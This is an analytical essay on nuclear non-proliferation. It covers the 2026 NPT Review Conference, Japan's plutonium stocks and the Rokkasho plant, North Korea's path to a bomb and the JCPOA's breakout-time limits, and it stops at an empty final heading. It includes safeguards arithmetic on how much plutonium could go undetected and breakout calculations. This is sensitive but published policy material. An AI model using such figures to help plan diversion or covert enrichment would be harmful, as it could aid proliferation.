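The 2026 Review Conference broke down over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. The final draft included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be named, and objected to the loss of an earlier passage about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference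 Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The disputed sentence would have added little law. Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, and the sentence did not mention enrichment.

Some less prominent edits had more bearing on the compliance gap. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) compares the drafts. The first version described a safeguards agreement together with an additional protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. The final version dropped this and again called adopting the protocol a voluntary, sovereign decision. It also urged all members not to attack nuclear facilities "devoted exclusively to peaceful purposes". An earlier draft did not include the word "exclusively". A government that wanted to bomb an enrichment plant could argue that the plant was not exclusively peaceful,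 and the plant's owner would find it hard to prove otherwise.

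## Plutonium separation in Japan and North Korea

Japan and North Korea both separated plutonium while they belonged to the NPT. Japan owns enough for thousands of bombs, has built none, and is still a member. North Korea had a few tens of kilograms when it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. Both countries used much the same process, in which operators chop up spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and extract the uranium and plutonium with an organic solvent.

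### How Japan got American consent

The treaty did not require Japan to get permission before it reprocessed spent fuel, but most of the uranium in Japanese reactors had been enriched in the United States. Under a 1968 cooperation agreement, Japan could reprocess that uranium only if both governments found that safeguards would work. Japan's first reprocessing plant, a French design at Tokai on the coast north-east of Tokyo, was nearly ready to run when Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. India's nuclear test three years earlier had turned American opinion against plutonium. Carter put off commercial reprocessing at home indefinitely and pressed other countries to do the same.

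Japan had almost no fuel of its own and had already paid for the Tokai plant. After months of hard bargaining, the United States and Japan agreed in September 1977 that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, and the United States kept extending the permission. In return, Japan dropped its plan to make pure plutonium oxide. Tokai instead blended its plutonium with uranium to produce a mixed powder, the raw material for mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel. Blending is only a small barrier to weapons use, because a chemist can separate the two again without heavy shielding. The IAEA gives mixed oxide the same conversion time as pure plutonium oxide, one to three weeks.

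A new agreement in 1988 replaced these case-by-case permissions with thirty years of advance consent, despite objections in Congress. The United States can suspend the consent in extreme cases, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. Since 2018 the agreement has continued automatically, and either side can end it on six months' notice. South Korea, also an American ally with a large reactor fleet, spent decades asking for similar consent. The two countries have the same rights under the NPT, so the difference in their treatment came from American policy.

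### Rokkasho

Tokai stopped reprocessing in 2007 and Japan is now dismantling it. Its successor is a far larger plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997 (Suzuki 2023, *Rokkasho redux*). Test runs with spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 exposed technical problems, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident the operator also had to meet stricter safety rules.

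By May 2026 the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, had moved the completion date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government said the deadline stood. A Nuclear Regulation Authority meeting record, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026), shows that the operator was still preparing an amended design application in early September.

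If the schedule holds, Rokkasho will separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. In the fiscal year starting in April 2030, it would separate 3.2 tonnes from 400 tonnes of spent fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Each tonne of fuel would yield 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity. The operator puts the plant's maximum capacity at 800 tonnes of fuel a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

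### Forty-four tonnes

Japan already owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes of it in Japan, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy. The stock is this large mostly because Japanese power companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. The last column of the table divides the official figures by 8 kg and rounds to the nearest ten.

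| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Japan, reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 470 |
| Japan, fuel fabrication plants | 3,907 | 490 |
| Japan, reactors and research sites | 2,224 | 280 |
| Total | 44,392 | 5,550 |

Japan could quickly obtain only part of this plutonium, because more than three quarters of it is in Europe. Some of the rest is in finished fuel. In 2025, a shipment of 32 fresh MOX assemblies arrived from France containing about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, or 40 kg per assembly. To use that plutonium, a state would have to take the assemblies apart and separate it chemically, though fresh fuel is far less radioactive than spent fuel and therefore easier to handle.

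The material is also less suitable for bombs than weapons-grade plutonium, though it can still be used in them. Fissile isotopes make up about two thirds of the stock in Japan, while weapon designers prefer more than 93 percent plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, which complicate the design and can set off the chain reaction too early. Even so, the United States exploded a device made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and its Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple design would yield a kiloton or more. The IAEA's 8 kg figure applies to both reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium.

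Japan's stated policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and, since 2018, to shrink the stock. The Japan Times (2019) reported 45.7 tonnes at the end of 2018, so the stock fell by only 1.3 tonnes in seven years. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects it to dip to about 43.6 tonnes by March 2028, then climb to as much as 45 tonnes a year later because of Rokkasho. The Commission calls the increase temporary, because plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to return to power stations as fuel.

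Whether the rise is temporary depends on how much plutonium the reactors use. Only four were running on MOX fuel in February 2026, and the power companies plan to use 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, and none in fiscal 2028. Burning 3.2 tonnes a year would take more than four times the current best rate. The Commission has told the companies to keep supply and demand in balance, which would require running Rokkasho well below its planned output unless many more reactors switch to MOX.

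### Compliant and latent

The legal case for Japan is strong. Japan brought an additional protocol into force in 1999, which gives the IAEA wider access and allows it to draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country has remained in peaceful activities. To draw this conclusion, the agency must find no sign that the country diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Japan's Office for Atomic Energy Policy reports that Japan received the broader conclusion again in June 2026, for activities in 2025.

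Japan also says what the plutonium is for. The government has published its holdings every year since 1994, and the power companies publish plans for using theirs. Domestic law has limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes since 1955. The test for compliance that William Foster gave the US Senate depends on the purpose of the activity. By that test, Japan is about as clear a case of compliance as reprocessing allows, because it has a large reactor fleet, publishes its holdings and plans to burn the plutonium in those reactors.

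Japan's public plutonium accounts have become somewhat less detailed. Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material* that, since the figures for the end of 2022, the government has merged the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited with those of the state research agency and no longer itemises each facility and process. He expects the data to become more obscure once Rokkasho opens. IAEA inspectors still receive the detailed accounts.

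Critics call Japan a latent nuclear power for reasons that no inspection could remove. *The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty* (Franceschini, 2012) classed it as a "virtual nuclear weapon state", and its breakout time is zero. Japanese officials have also given some evidence of hedging. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, called the country's civil nuclear industry a tacit deterrent, because it would let Japan build a warhead fairly quickly.

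A planning paper and a politician's interview don't prove that Japan runs its fuel programme to keep a weapon option. Spent fuel storage could also explain why Rokkasho has survived. Aomori accepted spent fuel from all over Japan on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and has a written promise that the fuel will leave if the project fails. Storage pools at reactors elsewhere would then fill up, and some reactors might have to stop. A government with no interest in bombs could keep the project going for decades to avoid this.

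Japan also could not build a bomb within weeks. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported an internal government study which estimated that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years, a delay that breakout time does not include.

### One percent of several tonnes

To check the nuclear material at a plant, inspectors take the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with a new count. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors and plutonium stuck to equipment can both cause it. During 2025 Japan's reprocessing plants recovered no plutonium and shipped out almost none, but the accounts for their 3.8 tonnes still came out 3.2 kg short.

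A running plant is much harder to account for. Nobody can measure the plutonium in spent fuel accurately until the fuel has dissolved, and afterwards some of it stays behind in pipes, sludge and waste. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of one percent for closing the plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. This is one standard deviation, written σ. For Rokkasho at its planned 2030 output,

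σ = 0.01 × 3,200 kg = 32 kg

or four significant quantities. In roughly one honest year out of three, the books would be off by at least that much in one direction or the other.

Inspectors therefore have to choose how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years, the threshold is 1.645σ, or 53 kg. Suppose someone takes 8 kg over the year. The chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent, so the books would hardly register the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium. To have a 95 percent chance of detection, the missing amount must reach

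(1.645 + 1.645) × 32 kg ≈ 105 kg

or 13 significant quantities. At Rokkasho's full capacity, with 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year, both the threshold and the detectable amount double. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, published the best-known calculation of this kind in 1990.

Closing the books more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. With twelve balances a year, each covers 267 kg, σ falls to 2.7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 9 kg. In practice inspectors do somewhat worse, because every balance also requires measuring the material inside the equipment at that moment. A thief could still take about a kilogram each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the detectable loss over a whole year is about 30 kg. If they share a cause, such as a badly calibrated tank, they add up and the detectable loss returns to 105 kg.

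Real plants have had gaps of this size. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts at Tokai were short by 206 kg of plutonium after 25 years of operation, about 3 percent of all the plant had handled. After further study it cut the figure to 59 kg and attributed most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell, and operators took about eight months to notice. Nobody stole anything in either case, but it took far too long to establish that from the accounts alone.

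### The IAEA's answer and the critics' reply

Because accounting has these limits, the agency also relies on physical barriers and surveillance. At Rokkasho, inspectors began work during construction, checking the pipework against the drawings before radiation made the process cells inaccessible. Sensors in the tanks measure the level, density and temperature of the solutions. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the routes by which plutonium could leave, samples go to an on-site laboratory, and inspectors are to be present around the clock when the plant runs. Anyone who diverted 8 kg within the accounting's measurement error would still have to get it out of a shielded building without being detected by these other measures.

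That is a good answer to the arithmetic, which assumes that inspectors have only the accounts, but it is hard to say how good. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a material balance will reveal a loss of 8 kg. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for cameras, seals and tank sensors together, because it depends on how the operator tries to divert material.

*Falling Behind* (Sokolski 2008) argues that none of this gives timely warning. Sokolski wanted the IAEA to admit this publicly and to list which activities allow timely warning and which do not. He also objected that the agency published only totals for unaccounted material, without a breakdown by country.

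His most serious point is that a government could openly expel the inspectors and convert a reprocessing plant to military use overnight. Better tank sensors would not help, since everyone would know at once. For Japan, this matters more than the one percent. Japan already has 1,240 significant quantities at home, so it has little reason to smuggle out one more. If it ever decided to build a bomb, it could take the declared stock.

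### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly under Soviet pressure and in the hope of getting Soviet power reactors. At the time, it was starting up a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, that ran on natural uranium and could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. An IAEA mistake contributed to the early delay: the agency sent North Korea the wrong model text. During those six years, North Korea built what it called a radiochemical laboratory, which was a reprocessing plant as long as two football pitches.

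The agreement took effect in April 1992. In its declaration the following month, North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from some damaged fuel rods, and had recovered about 90 grams.

Inspectors checked North Korea's declaration by working out when its plutonium had been separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. Samples from Yongbyon indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium it had presented. The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea had hidden a few grams of plutonium or several kilograms. American intelligence thought the country might have enough for one or two bombs.

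Two sites that seemed to hold reprocessing waste could have settled the question, but satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. In June, with one day of the notice period left, it "suspended" the withdrawal after talks with the United States. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors select samples, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made before.

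### The Agreed Framework

The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in June 1994. Former president Carter flew to Pyongyang instead, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors, and stayed in the NPT. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water power reactors by a target date of 2003, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one ran. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until the key nuclear components of the new reactors were due to arrive.

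The freeze held for eight years. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, North Korea separated no more plutonium there, and the two larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year, decayed beyond use. But the 8,000 rods, which contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, stayed in a pond near the reprocessing plant. They were to leave the country only as the new reactors neared completion. Throughout the agreement, North Korea was therefore a few months from having several bombs' worth of separated plutonium, and only the inspectors and the promised benefits restrained it.

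The agreement broke down over uranium. In the late 1990s North Korea began secretly buying centrifuge technology, partly from A. Q. Khan's network. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang and said afterwards that they had admitted to an enrichment programme. They later denied it. American agencies became less sure how far the programme had advanced by 2002, but it did exist, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting Americans a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges.

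In November 2002 the consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon, covered the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day.

### A disputed exit

North Korea argued that it could leave the treaty on one day's notice because it had already served 89 days of the three-month notice period in 1993. The treaty has no procedure for suspending a withdrawal, so other governments could reasonably say that the 1993 notice had lapsed and the three months had to start again. Even then, North Korea would have remained a member only until April 2003. A more lasting objection, which Japan was still pressing in 2026, is that a state's withdrawal does not excuse violations it committed as a member.

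The treaty's members never ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal had taken effect. At their meeting in the spring of 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on a table. The usual count of 191 members still includes North Korea. After the 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the treaty, which left open whether it was still a member.

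### How long the last stretch took

North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003, about six months after it expelled the inspectors. In January 2004 it let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, see the empty storage pond and hold a jar of what looked like plutonium metal. In February 2005 it announced that it had nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006, but the yield was below one kiloton, far less than it had intended.

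| Period | What North Korea did | Standing under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| December 1985 to April 1992 | Ran the reactor, built the reprocessing plant, separated some plutonium | Member, but years late with its safeguards agreement |
| May 1992 to October 1994 | Made a false declaration, refused a special inspection, unloaded the reactor | In breach of safeguards |
| October 1994 to December 2002 | Kept its plutonium work frozen, bought enrichment technology in secret | Under inspection at Yongbyon, cheating elsewhere |
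| December 2002 to June 2003 | Expelled inspectors, announced its exit, reprocessed 8,000 rods | In breach, then outside by its own account |
| July 2003 to October 2006 | Built and tested a bomb | Outside by its own account |

All the equipment, and all the irradiated fuel in those rods, dated from before North Korea joined the treaty or from its years as a member. If it had signed its safeguards agreement on time and declared every gram, the treaty would have allowed it to build up plutonium, as Japan did, and then withdraw with three months' notice. A separate 1992 agreement with South Korea, which North Korea also broke, barred both countries from having enrichment or reprocessing plants.

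North Korea tested a nuclear device 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty, and it spent only about six of those months separating plutonium. It may have had a crude device well before the 2006 test and timed the test for political reasons, so 45 months is an upper limit on how long it needed. That was still far longer than the response time most breakout calculations would have allowed. Other governments also had warning, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors openly. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. China opposed sanctions, and the Council met in April without taking action. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme five days after the test.

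### Why the same technology led to different results

Anyone judging by quantities of plutonium would have suspected Japan rather than North Korea. The 25 to 30 kg that North Korea separated from its fuel rods in 2003 is less than the one percent uncertainty in a year's plutonium balance at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. At its planned rate, Rokkasho would separate that much in about three days.

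Openness distinguishes the two cases far better. North Korea delayed inspection, lied about a small amount of plutonium and refused to let inspectors examine two waste dumps. Japan accepted wider inspection than the treaty requires. Yet openness is easier for a state that feels secure, and Japan has had an American defence commitment throughout. Building a bomb would also put at risk that alliance, American consent to reprocess and the imported fuel for Japan's reactors. North Korea lost its main protector when the Soviet Union collapsed, traded little with the countries that objected, and concluded that a bomb was worth more than two power reactors that were years behind schedule.

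Other governments' confidence in Japan rests partly on inspections and partly on their judgment of its alliances and aims, which inspectors cannot verify. Those alliances and aims could change in a few years, but the plutonium already in Japan would last fourteen years at the rate its reactors are due to use it in fiscal 2026 (0.7 tonnes a year).

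## The 2015 Iran agreement and its one-year breakout time

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, and other governments spent the next thirteen years trying to stop or limit the programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. American negotiators wanted limits that would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb.

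### From a secret plant to a two-month breakout time

Iran had been getting centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network since the mid-1980s. In February 2003 it acknowledged the Natanz plant and let IAEA inspectors visit. Iran then had about 100 centrifuges in a pilot unit, at a site meant for about 50,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Building the plant in secret was arguably legal, because Iran's safeguards rules then required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors later found that Iran had breached the rules by processing and enriching small amounts of uranium for years without reporting it.

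The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions on the country that December.

Iran kept expanding its enrichment programme. According to IAEA counts tabulated by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the programme, the main Natanz plant had no centrifuges enriching uranium in February 2007, 3,936 two years later, and 8,808 by February 2012. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, officially to fuel a research reactor.

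By November 2013 Iran had installed 18,472 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m. It held about seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas and nearly 200 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent. The Arms Control Association puts its breakout time then at two to three months, while *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the agreement from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts it at one to two. An interim deal that month stopped Iran from enriching to 20 percent and installing more centrifuges, but left the existing centrifuges and low-enriched stock in place. Estimates of breakout time in 2015 were still two to three months.

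### Turning a year into quantities

An inspector can count centrifuges and weigh gas but cannot observe a breakout time. Even so, an American summary of the talks in April 2015 included a requirement that Iran's enrichment research be consistent with a breakout time of at least one year for the first ten years (Common Dreams, 2015). The final agreement's technical annex, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes as *Nuclear-related measures*, specifies machines, weights, enrichment levels and places, and never mentions breakout time.

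Negotiators could trade the number of centrifuges against the size of the enriched uranium stock. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), the United States first proposed 1,500 IR-1s. At 0.9 SWU a year per machine, these would need about 13 months to make one bomb's worth of material, even from an unlimited stock of 3.67 percent uranium. Iran insisted on keeping far more machines. With 5,060 machines and an unlimited stock, breakout would take less than four months, so the stock had to shrink as well. Shrinking the stock alone would not have been enough, because the roughly 9,900 machines Iran was running would still have needed only about six months.

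The agreement limited both. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz. It had to remove about two thirds of its installed machines, including every IR-2m, but not destroy them. They were stored at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, and Iran could use the spare IR-1s only to replace broken ones. Workers also removed pipes, valves and the electronics that control the machines' speed, which would make reinstallation slower.

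Iran could test a few advanced centrifuges with uranium, but had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together so that testing did not add to its stock of enriched uranium. Iran also needed the Joint Commission's approval before building a prototype of any new centrifuge design. Iran, the six other governments and the EU each had a vote on the commission.

The agreement limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg of gas at 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Iran had nearly 12 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in various forms before the agreement, and shipped most of it to Russia in December 2015. The 3.67 percent ceiling also stopped Iran from rebuilding its stock of 20 percent uranium, which takes about nine tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

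Fordow had separate limits because it is inside a mountain and would be much harder to destroy from the air than Natanz. FPRI argued that a breakout under attack could succeed only at Fordow, where a longer breakout time would matter less to Iran. The annex barred uranium enrichment and all nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. Iran could keep up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, with a third making non-radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry and the rest idle.

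The agreement blocked the plutonium route by requiring Iran to redesign a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. The original design used natural uranium and was suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium. Iran had to fill the reactor's core vessel with concrete and build a smaller reactor that used enriched fuel. Each 250-day cycle of the new design would leave about 850 grams of plutonium-239 in the core, at 78 percent purity. It would take more than seven core loads, or about five years of operation, to accumulate one significant quantity. Iran also agreed to send the spent fuel abroad for the life of the reactor and not to reprocess any spent fuel for 15 years.

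The periods in the table start on 16 January 2016. On that day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended.

| Commitment | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
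| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing, and no work on uranium or plutonium metal | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Daily inspector access to Natanz on request, and monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
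| Shipping out Arak's spent fuel | Life of the reactor | No date |
| No work on four kinds of weapons technology | Unlimited | No date |

These limits closed much of the compliance gap while they lasted. The NPT lets a state stockpile any amount of enriched uranium unless someone can show that it wants a bomb, whereas the JCPOA made any stockpile above 300 kilograms a breach, whatever Iran intended. The restrictions in the last row of the table applied the same approach to weapons research. They covered computer models of nuclear explosions, systems that set off explosives at many points at once, certain high-speed cameras, and explosively driven neutron sources. The detonation systems and cameras have other uses, so Iran could ask the Joint Commission to approve them for non-nuclear work.

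### How the limits add up to a year

Enriching natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade material takes about 5,400 SWU. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and enriching each kilogram to 3.67 percent has already taken about 4.65 SWU (strategicsimplicity rounds this to 4.7). The stock therefore saves Iran about 940 SWU. At 0.9 SWU per machine, 5,060 IR-1s supply about 4,550 SWU a year. Breakout time is then

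(5,400 − 940) ÷ 4,550 = 0.98 years

or a little under 12 months.

The least certain number is the annual output of an IR-1 centrifuge. *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) reports that the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran assumed 0.66. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) also uses 0.9 to 1.0. The Wisconsin Project derived 0.79 from production at Natanz. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave a much higher figure in 2014, saying that the machines yielded a little under 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson think he was measuring by the weight of gas, in which case his figure would be about 1.3 by the weight of uranium.

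The United States had its own IR-1 centrifuges for checking its assumptions, according to a *New York Times* report that the Arms Control Association cites. It therefore did not have to rely on Iranian figures alone.

The table shows how breakout time changes with output, stock and the number of machines. It assumes reinstalled machines start work at once and each IR-2m performs 3.7 SWU a year, the Institute's figure for machines working in a full cascade.

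| Case | Work already done in the stock | Output per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement's limits, IR-1 at 0.9 SWU | 940 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 11.8 months |
| IR-1 at Iran's figure of 0.66 | 940 SWU | 3,340 SWU | 16.0 months |
| IR-1 at 1.3 | 940 SWU | 6,580 SWU | 8.1 months |
| Stock doubles to 600 kg of gas | 1,880 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 9.3 months |
| Iran reinstalls its 1,008 IR-2ms | 940 SWU | 8,280 SWU | 6.5 months |
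| Stock doubles and Iran reinstalls the IR-2ms | 1,880 SWU | 8,280 SWU | 5.1 months |

Reinstalling the IR-2ms would shorten breakout time the most. The Institute considered this a likely step in any breakout and put the resulting time at seven months. FPRI reported that the Institute's analysts could not think of any way to disable centrifuges that would take Iran more than six months to reverse. According to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Salehi claimed after the deal that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days. If he was right, and meant the 9,900 machines that had been running, breakout would have taken between six and seven months.

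Other omitted factors would lengthen the breakout time. Iran arranged the cascades at Natanz to make reactor fuel, and *Uranium* notes that this is not the best arrangement for making weapons-grade uranium. Rearranging them takes time, as does replacing machines that break. The model in strategicsimplicity's *Coming Up Short* reaches a year partly because of such delays. It assumes that Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of capacity and adds two cascades of IR-1s a month. Iran then needs seven months to accumulate about a tonne of low-enriched uranium and just under two more to enrich it to weapons grade. Reconfiguring the cascades takes most of the remaining time.

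The Wisconsin Project also estimated a year, but it assumed less productive machines and a smaller bomb that needs only 4,000 SWU, and it did not count the existing stock, so its agreement with the official estimate is partly luck. "About a year" was a fair estimate of breakout time under the limits unless Iran used its stored machines, in which case seven months was fairer.

### Why negotiators wanted a year

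The twelve-month figure did not come from a formula. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that Iran's breakout time was about two months. Asked whether he was aiming for a year, he said that six to twelve months would be "significantly more" but did not commit to either, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Kerry: Talks Aim to Extend Breakout Window*. By 2015 the American goal was at least a year, which Heinonen and Henderson explain as enough time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force. But Gary Samore, formerly President Obama's arms control coordinator, told FPRI that the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and American allies.

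Both explanations are plausible, and the agreement's procedures show how a disputed case could use up the time. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, they had 14 days to settle the matter. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

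Heinonen estimated that after inspectors visited a site, two rounds of environmental sampling and Iran's explanations would take about three months. The agreement's dispute procedure could take another 35 days. After that, any participant could start a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. Russia and China could not veto the return, because sanctions would resume unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that. These steps add up to about six months. A one-year breakout time would leave another six months for sanctions to work or for governments to prepare an attack.

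### Would governments have used the time?

In *The Iran Time Bomb*, former CIA director Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and Ray Takeyh, a historian of Iran, doubted that a year was enough time to respond. They expected that American intelligence would need months to become confident enough to bring a case to the president. Iran would then dispute the evidence, and Washington would have to persuade Russia and China that force might be necessary. They also predicted that Iranian cheating would be "incremental and never egregious", so no single violation would seem worth a crisis.

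The Crisis Group thought it mattered little whether the breakout time was six, 12 or 24 months, for nearly the opposite reason. It argued that making bomb material at a declared plant would be so brazen that inspectors would notice quickly, and American aircraft already in the region could strike within days. FPRI added that a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to be talked out of it. Iran might be less willing to start if it knew that the United States' only option would be a prompt attack.

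A short breakout time might deter Iran in that way, but it would also force a president to decide on war within weeks, using early and possibly wrong intelligence. A long breakout time still allows an early strike, but it also gives governments time to check the evidence and try sanctions first. That extra time seems worth having even if governments would waste some of it.

Supporters of the agreement also wanted to discourage Iran from attempting a breakout, a more modest aim than stopping one halfway. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes the goal as making breakout a more difficult and unattractive option. An Iranian leader would have had to accept a year of exposure to get material for one untested bomb. That gave Iran good reason not to attempt a breakout at its declared plants, but it did less to discourage slow cheating or a secret programme.

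### Slow cheating and secret plants

FPRI pointed out that, of the two main limits, Iran could more easily excuse exceeding the one on its uranium stock. It only had to keep running its permitted centrifuges and stop shipping out what they produced, and it could blame a broken conversion plant or a late ship. Exceeding the limit on centrifuges meant installing more machines, which inspectors would see and which would be hard to explain.

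At 4,550 SWU a year, the permitted centrifuges could produce another 300 kg of gas in about ten weeks. That would shorten the remaining breakout time by ten weeks, because making low-enriched uranium is the first part of a breakout. Iran could in effect begin a breakout while claiming a shipping problem. Inspectors with daily access to Natanz would know that the stock was growing, but governments would have to decide how long to accept Iran's excuses.

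In 2016 Iran twice exceeded the agreement's figure of 130 tonnes for heavy water, by less than a tonne each time. The IAEA reported the excess, and Iran sent it abroad. This was a small test of the agreement, because nobody had to decide how to punish a large or stubborn violation.

Heinonen and Henderson also objected to basing the cap on the number of centrifuges, because better performance could shorten the breakout time without any increase in that number. They wanted to limit total enrichment capacity to 5,000 SWU a year instead. The annex partly addressed this objection by requiring an agreed procedure for measuring centrifuge performance. According to *Uranium*, a significant improvement in the IR-1's performance would then have counted as exceeding the cap.

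Secret plants were harder to address, and Iran had already built one at Fordow. The one-year calculation did not apply to them, so the agreement relied on monitoring the supply chain. Inspectors were to track uranium from the ore stage to the conversion plant, count the tubes and bellows that form a centrifuge's rotor, and monitor the machines that make them. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium and centrifuge parts from monitored sites or build secret sources of both.

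This was a stronger answer than the NPT's ordinary safeguards provide, but it depended on knowing what Iran had at the start. In 2014 Heinonen said that Iran might have thousands of undeclared IR-2ms, or parts for them, outside the known plants, though he had no proof. Critics also objected to the 24-day wait for access to a suspicious site. In that time Iran could probably have cleaned up a small laboratory that tested explosives without nuclear material, though it would have found it hard to remove every trace of uranium from an enrichment hall.

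### The expiry dates

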